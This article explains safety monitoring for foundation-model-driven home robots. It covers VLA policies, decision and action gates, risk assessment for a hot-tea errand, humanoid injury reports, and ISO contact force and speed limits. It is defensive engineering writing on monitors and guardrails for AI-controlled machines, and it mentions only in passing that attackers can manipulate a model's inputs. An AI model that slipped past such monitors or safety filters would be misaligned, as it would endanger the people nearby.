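# Safety monitoring for home robots run by foundation models

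## How home robots are controlled and what a safety monitor does

A home robot does chores in a private household. Familiar kinds, such as robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, do one chore each. A newer kind runs on foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Such a robot can take a request in ordinary language and attempt chores it wasn't individually programmed to do. It also works within reach of children, older people, pets, hot liquids and breakable things. Safety monitoring means checking the robot's surroundings, plans, movements and condition while it acts, so that a person or system can intervene before a mistake hurts anyone.

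Suppose a parent asks the robot to take a mug of hot tea to a grandmother in the next room while a toddler plays on the floor in between. The ways a monitor can protect the toddler depend on how the robot turns the request into movement.

### From a request to a movement

The robot first uses cameras to see its surroundings and joint sensors to measure the position of its limbs. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text, can then identify objects and people in the images, such as a mug, an armchair and a child, even if nobody trained it on that particular mug.

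Next, the system plans the task. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a language model or VLM breaks the request into steps from a library of skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. For the tea, the plan might be to go to the counter, grasp the mug, walk to the armchair and hand the mug over.

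Each step then has to become motion. A policy is the learned program that chooses the robot's next movements from what it senses. In the newest robots the policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, divide a VLA into three parts. A visual encoder converts images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands. They write the policy as a probability distribution,

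$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has sensed up to then, $l$ is the instruction and $\theta$ stands for the network's learned parameters. Most VLAs learn this distribution by imitation: training raises the probability of whatever a human demonstrator did in the same situation. The result is a model of what demonstrators usually do, and nothing in the formula marks any action as forbidden.

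Many policies output an action chunk, a short run of $H$ future movements $a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}$, in one step from a single observation. Chunks make motion smoother, but the robot replans less often. A robot that walks at 1.4 metres a second and executes half a second of movement before using a new image covers 0.7 metres without reacting to changes, such as a toddler standing up. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reports in *Scaling Helix* that more frequent replanning let its parcel-handling robot correct itself mid-motion when a package shifted or a grasp missed.

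The last stage is a fast controller that turns target positions into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system in which a slow network called System 2 processes the scene and the language. System 1 converts System 2's output into targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 drives the motors 1,000 times a second, handling balance and contact.

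### Where a monitor can attach

The safety system has three components. A safety monitor checks the robot's surroundings, plans, movements or condition and raises an alarm. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes or blocks commands that would break a stated limit. A fallback is a prepared safe behaviour that replaces the task when a check fails. In the tea example, a monitor might detect the toddler moving into the robot's path, a filter might cap the robot's speed, and a fallback might put the mug down on the nearest stable surface out of the child's reach.

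When a robot has a separate planner and controller, a monitor can conveniently check the plan itself, which is in words or code. Kim and colleagues put a "decision gate" there, which can reject "hand the mug to the child" before the robot moves, then ask for a new plan or a clarification. Further down, they put an "action gate", which can alter motor commands regardless of the plan that produced them. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that mismatches in timing or representation between layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. For instance, a toddler may step into the robot's path in the two seconds after it plans to walk straight to the armchair.

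In an end-to-end robot, one network turns camera images into movement and may not produce a readable plan that a monitor could reject. The monitor can still check the instruction and images going in, and the action chunk or motor commands coming out. An action chunk contains joint angles or hand positions, so the monitor can use it to calculate where the hand will be in half a second, but not to tell whether the hand is holding something scalding. To detect that, the monitor has to analyze the camera images itself.

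Some developers also try to read the network's internal signals, called latents. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on latents unless the designer has deliberately exposed them, because a monitor that uses explicit plans, trajectories and commands is less likely to share the model's failures.

Helix 02 mixes the two designs. It has layers, but System 2 passes latents to System 1, so a decision gate has no sentence to read between them. System 1 sends joint targets as ordinary numbers, which a filter could check 200 times a second. Those targets go to System 0, another neural network, which has 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and learned entirely in simulation. Figure describes System 0 as the layer that keeps motion safe and stable. Because it adds its own movements to hold the robot upright, a filter placed above it cannot guarantee what the motors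 finally do. A final check therefore belongs after System 0, where it has about a millisecond for each decision.

### Three kinds of safety

Kim and colleagues divide the safety of such robots into three parts, and checks on each part catch failures that checks on the others miss.

Action safety means executing movements safely by avoiding collisions, staying within joint limits and keeping contact forces low. A robot that swings its elbow into an open cupboard door fails at action safety. Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense given the objects involved and the situation around them. A standard example is that a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, even if the arm can do so slowly, gently and without touching anything it shouldn't. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy. A robot that rolls up silently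 behind an older man may startle him and make him fall, even if it never touches him and its errand is sensible.

Kim and colleagues give an example that shows how the parts work together. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. They propose that the monitor turn the danger into a limit the action gate can enforce: a moving keep-out region around the child, with a radius that depends on the risk. They suggest 1.0 metre for a hot load and 0.3 metres when the only risk is a bump, though these distances are illustrations and not measured limits. The robot slows down, gives the child more room and sets the pan down further away. A fixed rule such as "hot object near child" would instead reject the plan and freeze the robot in mid-motion, still holding the pan. If the action gate cannot maintain the distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks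 a person. The same logic applies to the tea.

### Trained in or kept separate

Roboticists disagree about where this safety should come from. One approach is to train the model itself, using human feedback or written principles, so that it seldom proposes anything dangerous. Sinha and colleagues argue more broadly that safety should shape the training data, architecture, training, hardware and the robot's estimates of its own uncertainty. They call it a misconception that engineers can add safety once a capable robot exists, and they treat run-time checks as a final, complementary layer.

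There is a good argument for that ordering. A robot that attempts any chore can meet any household danger, so its guardrail must recognize an equally broad range of dangers. Interruptions can also be dangerous, as the frozen robot with the hot pan shows, and a robot that plans a wide path around the toddler from the start doesn't need to be interrupted.

Kim and colleagues answer that training improves typical behaviour but adds nothing to stop a failing model's commands from reaching the motors. Models become unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and serious accidents are rare in that data, so models have the least chance to learn from the worst failures. Attackers can also manipulate a model through its instructions or its camera images. Kim and colleagues therefore want a check that every command must pass and that shares no parameters or training objectives with the model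 it guards. An outside auditor could test such a check, and engineers could update it without retraining the robot.

Sinha and colleagues accept that no training will cover every situation, and that the later stages of training, which did much to make chatbots safer, are far less developed for robots. On the other side, Kim and colleagues accept that a guardrail built on a foundation model may share training data with the robot's own model and so miss the same hazards. Large models may also answer too slowly. If every check applies its strictest rule separately, the combined restrictions leave the robot hardly able to do anything.

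Almost nobody defends one approach alone, so the main question is how far a separate check can be relied on. That seems to depend on the hazard. The case for separate checks is strongest at the motors and weakens as recognizing the danger takes more understanding of the situation. A speed limit takes a little arithmetic on joint readings, which is easy to keep separate from the neural network. Flagging uncut blueberries as dangerous for a one-year-old (an example from Sinha and colleagues) takes broad knowledge of food and infants. The obvious source of that knowledge is another foundation model, and it is hard to establish that the second model is independent of the one running the robot.

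### How far home robots have come

By late 2026 companies were taking money for home humanoids that could not yet do housework reliably. The best-known is NEO, made by the robotics company 1X. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) lists the maker's specifications. NEO is 1.68 metres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body. It can carry about 25 kilograms and walks at about 1.4 metres a second, and its battery lasts roughly four hours. The maker also lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres a second, which a safety filter would have to prevent indoors.

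Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported on 2 October that 1X was accepting pre-orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promising that US deliveries would start in 2026. Salvador treated these as company plans, not as evidence of widespread use in homes, and public reports up to late October do not establish how many customers, if any, had received a robot. 1X says NEO will arrive with "basic autonomy" and that owners can schedule a remote expert for harder tasks. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described NEO more bluntly as a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

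The best evidence on autonomy comes from Figure, which published results on 17 September 2026 for a new model, Helix 2.5, tested in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) of tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version trained on the same task-specific data, but not pretrained on Figure's human behaviour dataset, Index, completed 9%.

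According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robots got no partial credit. They had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a single safety intervention by a human counted as failure. The robots had practised these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new.

Some of Figure's peers rejected the claim, saying that the model does not really generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That looks too harsh given the jump from 9% to 56%, though three rehearsed chores are weak evidence about a robot that must handle any request. The result also counts a toy left on the carpet and a moment when a person had to step in as the same kind of failure, so a safety engineer cannot tell from it how many of the 183 failures were harmless.

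Even a much better robot would need monitoring. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. They also cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024, though those figures aren't limited to home models.

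### Why a home is harder to monitor than a factory

Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. By BMW's account, which Salvador summarises, it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 operating hours. The robot repeated the same job, and BMW put up additional safety barriers and partitions, so a monitor in that setting has a narrow task. It can compare each movement with thousands of earlier ones and treat a person inside the barrier as an emergency.

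None of this applies in a living room. There is no fence, and the robot often has to come close to people to be useful, so a monitor that stopped it whenever someone was near would stop it constantly. People in the home also haven't been taught where to stand or how to halt the machine, as factory workers can be. A toddler may grab the robot's leg, and a visitor may never have seen a home robot before.

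The layout of a room can change during the day, so a map of safe routes made in the morning may be wrong by lunch. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* describes scattered objects, narrow paths between furniture and soft things like towels that change shape as the robot handles them.

Requests to home robots are also open-ended. Sinha and colleagues note that someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but that person is unlikely to say so. The designer of a factory monitor can write down the whole job in advance and check the robot against it, which is harder in a home because the job changes with every request and people leave much of what makes it safe unstated.

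## Listing the hazards in a home and deciding what to monitor

A designer who can't describe a home robot's whole job can still work out how the robot might hurt someone. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains the established procedure machine builders use for this, called risk assessment. In this procedure, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as hot tea. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to a hazard, for instance when the robot carries the tea past a child.

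### Assessing the tea errand

From here on, the example is a two-armed robot carrying an open mug of hot tea through a living room at 1.4 metres a second while a four-year-old plays on the floor. The robot weighs 30 kilograms, the same as 1X's NEO.

The designer first defines the robot's limits: where it will work, how long it will last and what people will use it for. They also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a child climbing on the robot or a parent taping over a sensor that keeps stopping it. Sinha and colleagues add people who try a mildly unsafe request just to see whether the robot will comply. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the robot's life, including charging, cleaning and repair. At this stage the designer assumes that the robot has no safeguards, to find out which ones it needs.

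For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe an injury could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way.

If a risk is too high, safe design is the first way to reduce it. Hauke and colleagues describe a paper-cutting guillotine whose blade could injure a worker even at rest. Coupling the blade to a clamping bar that covers it at rest deals with the hazard without any sensor or control system. A spill-proof lid on the tea would work in much the same way. Protective functions come next, such as controls that slow the robot near the child or stop its arm. Warnings and instructions come last. For example, a manual that tells parents to keep children out of the room wouldn't protect a four-year-old who wanders in. Hauke and colleagues accept warnings and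 instructions as a substitute for technical protection only in exceptional cases, when that protection isn't economically reasonable.

The designer then repeats the assessment, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, an arm that stops suddenly to protect the child may spill the tea on them.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) applies the same order to hazards such as collisions, extreme temperatures and instability while carrying loads. It is a draft revision of the international standard for robots that do useful tasks for people outside industrial production. The draft requires designers who use existing figures on how fast people approach machines to consider whether those figures fit elderly people and children.

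The table below covers the tea errand. The times are simple calculations from assumed distances and speeds, so a designer would replace them with measurements from the actual robot.

| Hazard | Signal that would reveal it | Time available before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: the robot walks into the child | Distance between the child and the nearest part of the robot | 0.7 s if the child is 1 m ahead |
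| Trapping: the arm pins the child's hand against a table | Width of the gap, then motor torque that rises while the arm slows | 0.2 s for a 5 cm gap closing at 0.25 m/s |
| Falling: the robot topples onto the child | Tilt of the body and pressure under the feet | About 1.2 s from a 5-degree lean, if a 1.68 m robot falls like a rigid pole |
| Spilling: tea lands on the child | Tilt and acceleration of the mug | 0.3 s for tea to fall 0.4 m |
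| Handle within reach: the robot puts the mug down near the table's edge | Position of the mug relative to the edge and the child's reach | 2 s if the child is 2 m away and walks at 1 m/s; the hazard lasts until the tea cools |
| Contested order: the child asks for the grandmother's mug | Who is speaking, and a conflict with the parent's request | Several seconds, if the robot can hold the mug steady |

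A robot cannot control tea once it has left the mug, so preventing a spill depends on how the robot moves and stops beforehand. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

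A walking robot that braked steadily over 0.87 seconds would travel 0.6 metres before stopping. If a child were a metre ahead, the robot would have the remaining 0.4 metres, or just under 0.3 seconds, to detect the child and start braking. A robot that finishes a half-second action chunk before using a new image would brake too late.

### Recorded injuries

Records of real accidents would help a designer estimate severity and probability. In the best-known recent case, on 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Urumqi, in north-western China. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and was performing near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. Nobody has established the exact cause. Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the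 Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If they are right, the mistake was letting a child stand within range of a planned kick.

An earlier and worse injury is better documented. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. She lost four baby teeth and needed stitches. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The museum said the robot's operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a control error. The girl's mother, who had watched the surveillance video several times, said her daughter was standing still and there was no barrier. She also said nobody had given the family the robot's logs or the operator's training records.

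*Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, instead attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". The museum's explanation comes from closer to the event, but it is also convenient for the museum, because the operator worked for a contractor. The logs might show which explanation is correct.

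Barriers were also missing in Chengdu in February 2026, when a humanoid left its planned path and knocked over and bruised an elderly spectator, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026). A Unitree G1 copying a person's movements kicked an engineer, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) describes robots that thrashed about or ran into barriers because of technical failures, damaging property.

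All these accidents happened at shows or tests, and none of the reports traces an injury to a foundation model's choice of action. The accidents help show how badly a humanoid can hurt a child, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a home robot would do so.

No published injury statistics appear to exist for general-purpose robots in private homes. The available figures are mostly industrial. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* reports no adverse events caused by its robot, but the trial was small and took place in care facilities. With so few general-purpose robots in homes, a lack of reported injuries there is weak evidence of safety.

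Better data could come from a system that already tracks injuries from other household products. *Furniture and television tip-over injuries to children* uses records from about 100 US hospitals, chosen to represent more than 5,300, where staff code emergency visits by the product involved. The same method could count injuries from toppling robots once enough homes have robots and hospitals code them as a separate product.

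### How reliable the arm's stop must be

A protective function that stops the arm before it hits the child can itself fail, for instance if a sensor stops working unnoticed. Machinery standards define five performance levels, from a to e, each covering a range for the function's average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. It leads to an injury only if the function is then needed.

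The table gives the ranges from Hauke and colleagues and applies them to an imaginary fleet of 10,000 robots, each working four hours a day, or 14.6 million hours a year in total.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 146 to 1,460 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 44 to 146 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 to 44 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 to 15 |
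| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 to 1.5 |

The designer finds the required level by answering three questions about the hazard, leaving out any benefit from the function itself.

- **Would the injury normally heal?** A blow to the face or a splash of hot tea can scar a child permanently, so the designer has to choose the serious category.
- **How much time do people spend in danger?** Exposure counts as frequent if someone enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spends over a twentieth of the operating time there. On a four-hour battery charge, a twentieth is 12 minutes. A robot that tidies up around a child could easily exceed that.
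- **Could the person get out of the way?** Nobody can count on a four-year-old absorbed in a game to dodge an arm.

Serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoidance lead to level e, the strictest, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Hauke and colleagues reach the same level for the main safety functions of their guillotine.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Level d is sufficient if the child rarely comes within reach or the arm moves slowly enough to dodge, and level c is sufficient if both are true. The designer can't rely on a speed limit in the robot's ordinary control software, because that software may be what fails, but could rely on motors that are physically unable to move the arm too fast to dodge.

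The method also lets designers lower the level by one when reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines shows that a dangerous event is improbable. Home humanoids have too short a record to show this, so without injury data their designers have to work to the higher level.

Safe design can lower the requirement further. With a spill-proof lid and an arm too weak to cause lasting injury, the harm is classed as reversible and the requirement drops from e to c, even if the child is often nearby and can't dodge. The upper limit on failures is then 30 times higher.

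These hourly figures cover only equipment that breaks, so they leave out errors such as a working vision model mistaking a crouching child for a cushion. Whether a learned component can meet a performance level at all is a separate problem.

### Dangers that a fixed list misses

The tea table covers one errand, but a home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible sets of three, before the designer considers who is present or what happened earlier. Sinha and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the common-sense rules a general-purpose robot would need. ISO's draft has one heading for "autonomous decisions and actions" alongside headings for batteries and noise, but for a robot that accepts any request, that one heading has to cover a very wide range of dangers.

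Tsai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot plans a path that keeps its arm well away from the pitcher, but when it lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table.

A collision check would pass this plan because the robot stays a safe distance from every obstacle along the planned path. The danger comes from a connection between two objects, which the check doesn't cover. Waiting for the pitcher to move would also be risky, since it would take only 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high.

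The robot therefore has to check where the cord runs before it pulls. If it can't tell whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask the user. They also propose a test that changes only the route of the cord and keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. A robot that behaves identically in both cases hasn't taken the danger into account. If the robot leaves the lamp where it is and the pitcher stays safe, it has failed the task without harming anyone or anything, which they call safe non-completion.

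A designer can't list every arrangement of lamps, cords and pitchers, but can write three shorter lists. The first contains harmful outcomes, such as burns, crushed fingers, falls, cuts, choking, poisoning and fire. The second describes the people and animals in the home and what makes them vulnerable: a four-year-old who puts things in her mouth, a grandmother who is unsteady on her feet, a visitor with a peanut allergy. The third contains dangerous properties of objects, such as being hot, sharp, heavy, toxic, small enough to swallow or attached to something else. A monitor can then check whether an action could combine a property with a person or animal to produce one of the outcomes. This check covers the pitcher because the lamp is attached to a cord and broken glass cuts.

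Tsai and colleagues take a similar approach to a robot carrying a hot drink. They start with one outcome to avoid, a spill on a person or animal, and consider different possible causes. If a chair moves into the path, the robot should reroute or stop. If a new task arrives while the robot is still holding the drink, it should put the drink somewhere safe first. It should limit or refuse a command to move dangerously fast, and compensate or stop if the floor is more slippery than expected. If one component fails to detect a person, another should block the unsafe movement.

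This approach still depends on the robot recognizing the properties, and some are hard to see. Hot tea can look like cold tea, and bleach on a cloth may not be visible. Tsai and colleagues recommend treating an unresolved fact as unknown rather than safe. The robot would then assume the tea in the mug is hot until it has evidence otherwise, so it would sometimes carry cold tea more slowly than necessary.

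## Setting limits on force, pressure and speed

A robot that hands out mugs and tidies up around children will sometimes bump into a child, so its designer has to decide how hard a bump can be. Nobody has settled that limit for home robots. When ISO (2014) published ISO 13482, its safety standard for personal care robots, it noted that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. The closest substitute is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO carried the specification's contact limits unchanged into the 2025 edition of its main industrial robot standard, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). Designers of home robots can borrow these limits, although ISO wrote them for factory workers.

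### Bumps, traps and edges

In quasi-static contact, the robot presses on a body part that can't move away, such as a child's hand between the arm and a table. Transient contact is a brief impact from which the body part can recoil. ISO/TS 15066 sets the boundary between the two at half a second. People tolerate more force briefly than continuously, so the limits double for a brief impact on most of the body, but not on the head and face.

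Each body region has a limit on force and another on pressure, which is force divided by contact area. The corner of a metal tray can hurt someone with very little force because its contact area is tiny. A padded forearm keeps the pressure low, but its push can still damage deeper tissue or knock a person over. According to *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), a contact fails if it exceeds either limit. ISO adopted the guide's table of limits.

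The table gives DGUV's limits for four body regions. The stiffness and effective mass values needed to calculate speed come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). Effective mass is the mass that a body part presents at the point of contact.

| Body region | Pressure limit, trapped (N/cm²) | Force limit, trapped (N) | Multiplier for a brief impact | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
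|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead and temple | 110 to 130 | 130 | None | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | None | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 120 to 170 | 140 | 2 | 25 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 190 to 300 | 140 | 2 | 75 | 0.6 |

For scale, 65 newtons is about the weight of a 6.6 kg object.

DGUV also tells factories to arrange the work so that the robot can't reach anyone's head, even if people misuse it. That's feasible when the arm sits on a bench and the workers stand. In a living room, a robot's hands do much of their work within a metre of the floor, and a four-year-old's head may be anywhere in that range.

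### The volunteers behind the numbers

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults. The researchers pressed a small block against 29 places on each person's body, slowly increasing the pressure until the person signalled that it had become painful. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three out of four participants had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit.

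The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's researchers took them from a review of 180 publications. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) points out that nobody had verified these limits or the stiffness values in experiments on people.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, filled much of that gap with tests on 112 volunteers. They pinched the volunteers with a device like the one in Mainz and struck them with a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms. They raised the pendulum's speed by 0.05 metres a second with each swing, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer reported pain. Sleep masks and headphones kept the volunteers from tensing up before each impact. All the volunteers were of working age, 16 to 67, and doctors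 screened out anyone whose health might cause complications or bias the results.

Many of the new limits are much lower. Behrens and colleagues propose 110 newtons for an impact on the breastbone, compared with 280 in ISO/TS 15066, and 40 newtons for pinching the face, compared with 65. Hands tolerated more force than expected, with a limit of 330 newtons for an impact on the palm. The doubling for brief impacts also looks too high in some cases. With a blunt surface the average ratio was 1.8, and at the breastbone it was only 1.3.

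One study's statistical model estimates that men's pain threshold for a blunt impact on the breastbone is about 1.7 times women's. The study's proposed limits assume a group that is 70% male, which may suit a factory but not a home where only women live.

The Mainz pressure values may also be too high. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the test on 11 people, the Mainz values were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz value was 335 newtons per square centimetre and theirs was 49. Their sample was small, but Han and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also measured pain starting below the ISO values.

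Pain doesn't always mean injury. None of the 112 volunteers was injured, and Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load that causes pain. They ask whether pain limits make robots needlessly slow. However, Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, reported from a pilot study that pain thresholds were higher than injury thresholds, and that inspecting the skin missed injuries that MRI scans could show. These findings are hard to reconcile, and the pilot had groups of only 14, 4 and 3 people. Until someone runs a larger study, designers shouldn't assume a threefold margin between pain and injury. ISO began revising the thresholds in June 2025, in a project called *Collaborative Safety*.

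### From a force limit to a speed limit

In a bump, the force peaks within a fraction of a second, usually too soon for the robot to reduce it much. But the robot can control its speed beforehand, so the designer converts the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps for this conversion.

They treat the body's soft tissue as a spring of stiffness $k$. Compressing it until it pushes back with force $F$ stores the energy

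$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k}.$$

A robot part of effective mass $m_R$ then moves at speed $v$ into a body part of effective mass $m_H$ that is standing still. The tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is $m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by that moment is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\left(\frac{m_R v}{m_R + m_H}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1/m_H + 1/m_R}.$$

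All of it has gone into the spring. Setting the two energies equal and putting in the force limit gives the highest permissible speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming that the robot and the person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at maximum compression and any bounce comes later.

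Suppose the arm carrying the tea bumps an adult's chest. The force limit is twice 140, or 280 newtons, and the chest's stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 per metre. With 40 kilograms for the torso and 4 for the arm, the reduced mass $\mu$ is 3.64 kilograms. The speed limit is then 280 divided by the square root of 3.64 × 25,000, which is 0.93 metres a second. At that speed, the energy stored in the chest is about 1.6 joules.

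The arm's effective mass of 4 kilograms is the least certain input. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, so 4 kilograms would fit an arm with 7 kilograms of moving parts holding a half-kilogram mug. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this rule was often too cautious but missed dangerous effects in some postures. The true value depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. The rule also suits an arm on a fixed base better than one on a walking robot.

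The speed in the formula is the relative speed between the robot and the person. A child who walks into a motionless arm at 1 metre a second exceeds 0.93 metres a second, so slowing the robot can't keep every collision within the limit.

A trapped body part needs a stricter calculation because it can't move to absorb some of the impact. Zanella and colleagues represent this by making $m_H$ infinite, so that $\mu$ equals the robot's effective mass. The same 4-kilogram arm may then close on a trapped adult hand at only 0.26 metres a second, compared with 1.4 for a free one. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for trapping but keeps the masses the same, which would allow 0.71 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues rightly argue that this understates the danger. The 0.26 limit accounts only for the moving arm's energy, so the motors must also stop pushing before the force exceeds 140 newtons.

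### How an edge, a load and a child change the limit

The table changes one part of the chest example at a time.

| Contact | Changed inputs | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| The arm bumps an adult's chest | None | 0.93 m/s |
| An edge touches the chest over 0.5 cm² | Force limit of 120 N | 0.40 m/s |
| The arm carries 6.5 kg instead of the mug | Robot's effective mass of 10 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| The whole robot walks into the chest | Robot's effective mass of 30 kg | 0.43 m/s |
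| The arm bumps an adult's face | Face values for force, stiffness and mass | 0.16 m/s |

When the contact is with an edge, the pressure limit is reached before the force limit. The breastbone's limit of 120 newtons per square centimetre doubles to 240 for a brief impact, so a contact area of half a square centimetre allows at most 120 newtons. The real limit would be lower, since pressure concentrates at a corner. Behrens and colleagues class a contact area this small as sharp, and ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp surfaces on the robot. The remaining concern is sharp objects the robot picks up. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable when it is handling a knife, as a home robot that empties a dishwasher would every day.

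Zanella and colleagues say that doubling the contact area doubles the permissible speed. According to DGUV's figures, this holds at the breastbone only up to about 1.2 square centimetres. Above that area, the 280-newton force limit applies, no matter how broad or soft the surface is.

The walking robot is the most worrying case in the table for the tea errand. By this formula, a 30-kilogram robot moving at its normal 1.4 metres a second would hit an adult's chest with roughly 900 newtons, over three times the limit.

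Putting a child's smaller mass into the formula gives a misleading speed limit. If a 15-kilogram child's chest has an effective mass of 8 kilograms, the limit rises from 0.93 to 1.08 metres a second, because a lighter body is easier to push away. The higher limit is valid only if a child's chest can take the same force as an adult's, which nobody has shown. Height also matters, because a hand carrying a mug 90 centimetres above the floor would hit an adult's hip but a metre-tall child's face. Even the limit for an adult's face would restrict that hand to 0.16 metres a second.

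### Energy in a fall

An arm that obeys all these limits is still attached to a heavy body that can topple. If the mass of a 1.68-metre, 30-kilogram robot is spread evenly, its centre is 0.84 metres up, and falling flat releases about

$$mgh = 30 \times 9.81 \times 0.84 \approx 247 \text{ joules}.$$

This is an upper bound on the energy a child underneath could absorb, because the robot's centre of mass doesn't drop all the way to the floor, and the floor and the robot's frame absorb some of the energy. But it is more than 150 times the 1.6 joules allowed at an adult's chest, so even 1% of it would exceed that limit. If the robot fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second.

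Limiting the arm's force does not protect people from a robot that falls over. A lighter robot would help, as would a wide wheeled base with the battery at the bottom, or a rule that a standing robot stays further from a child on the floor than the robot's own height. In a small living room, that rule would often leave the robot no way through.

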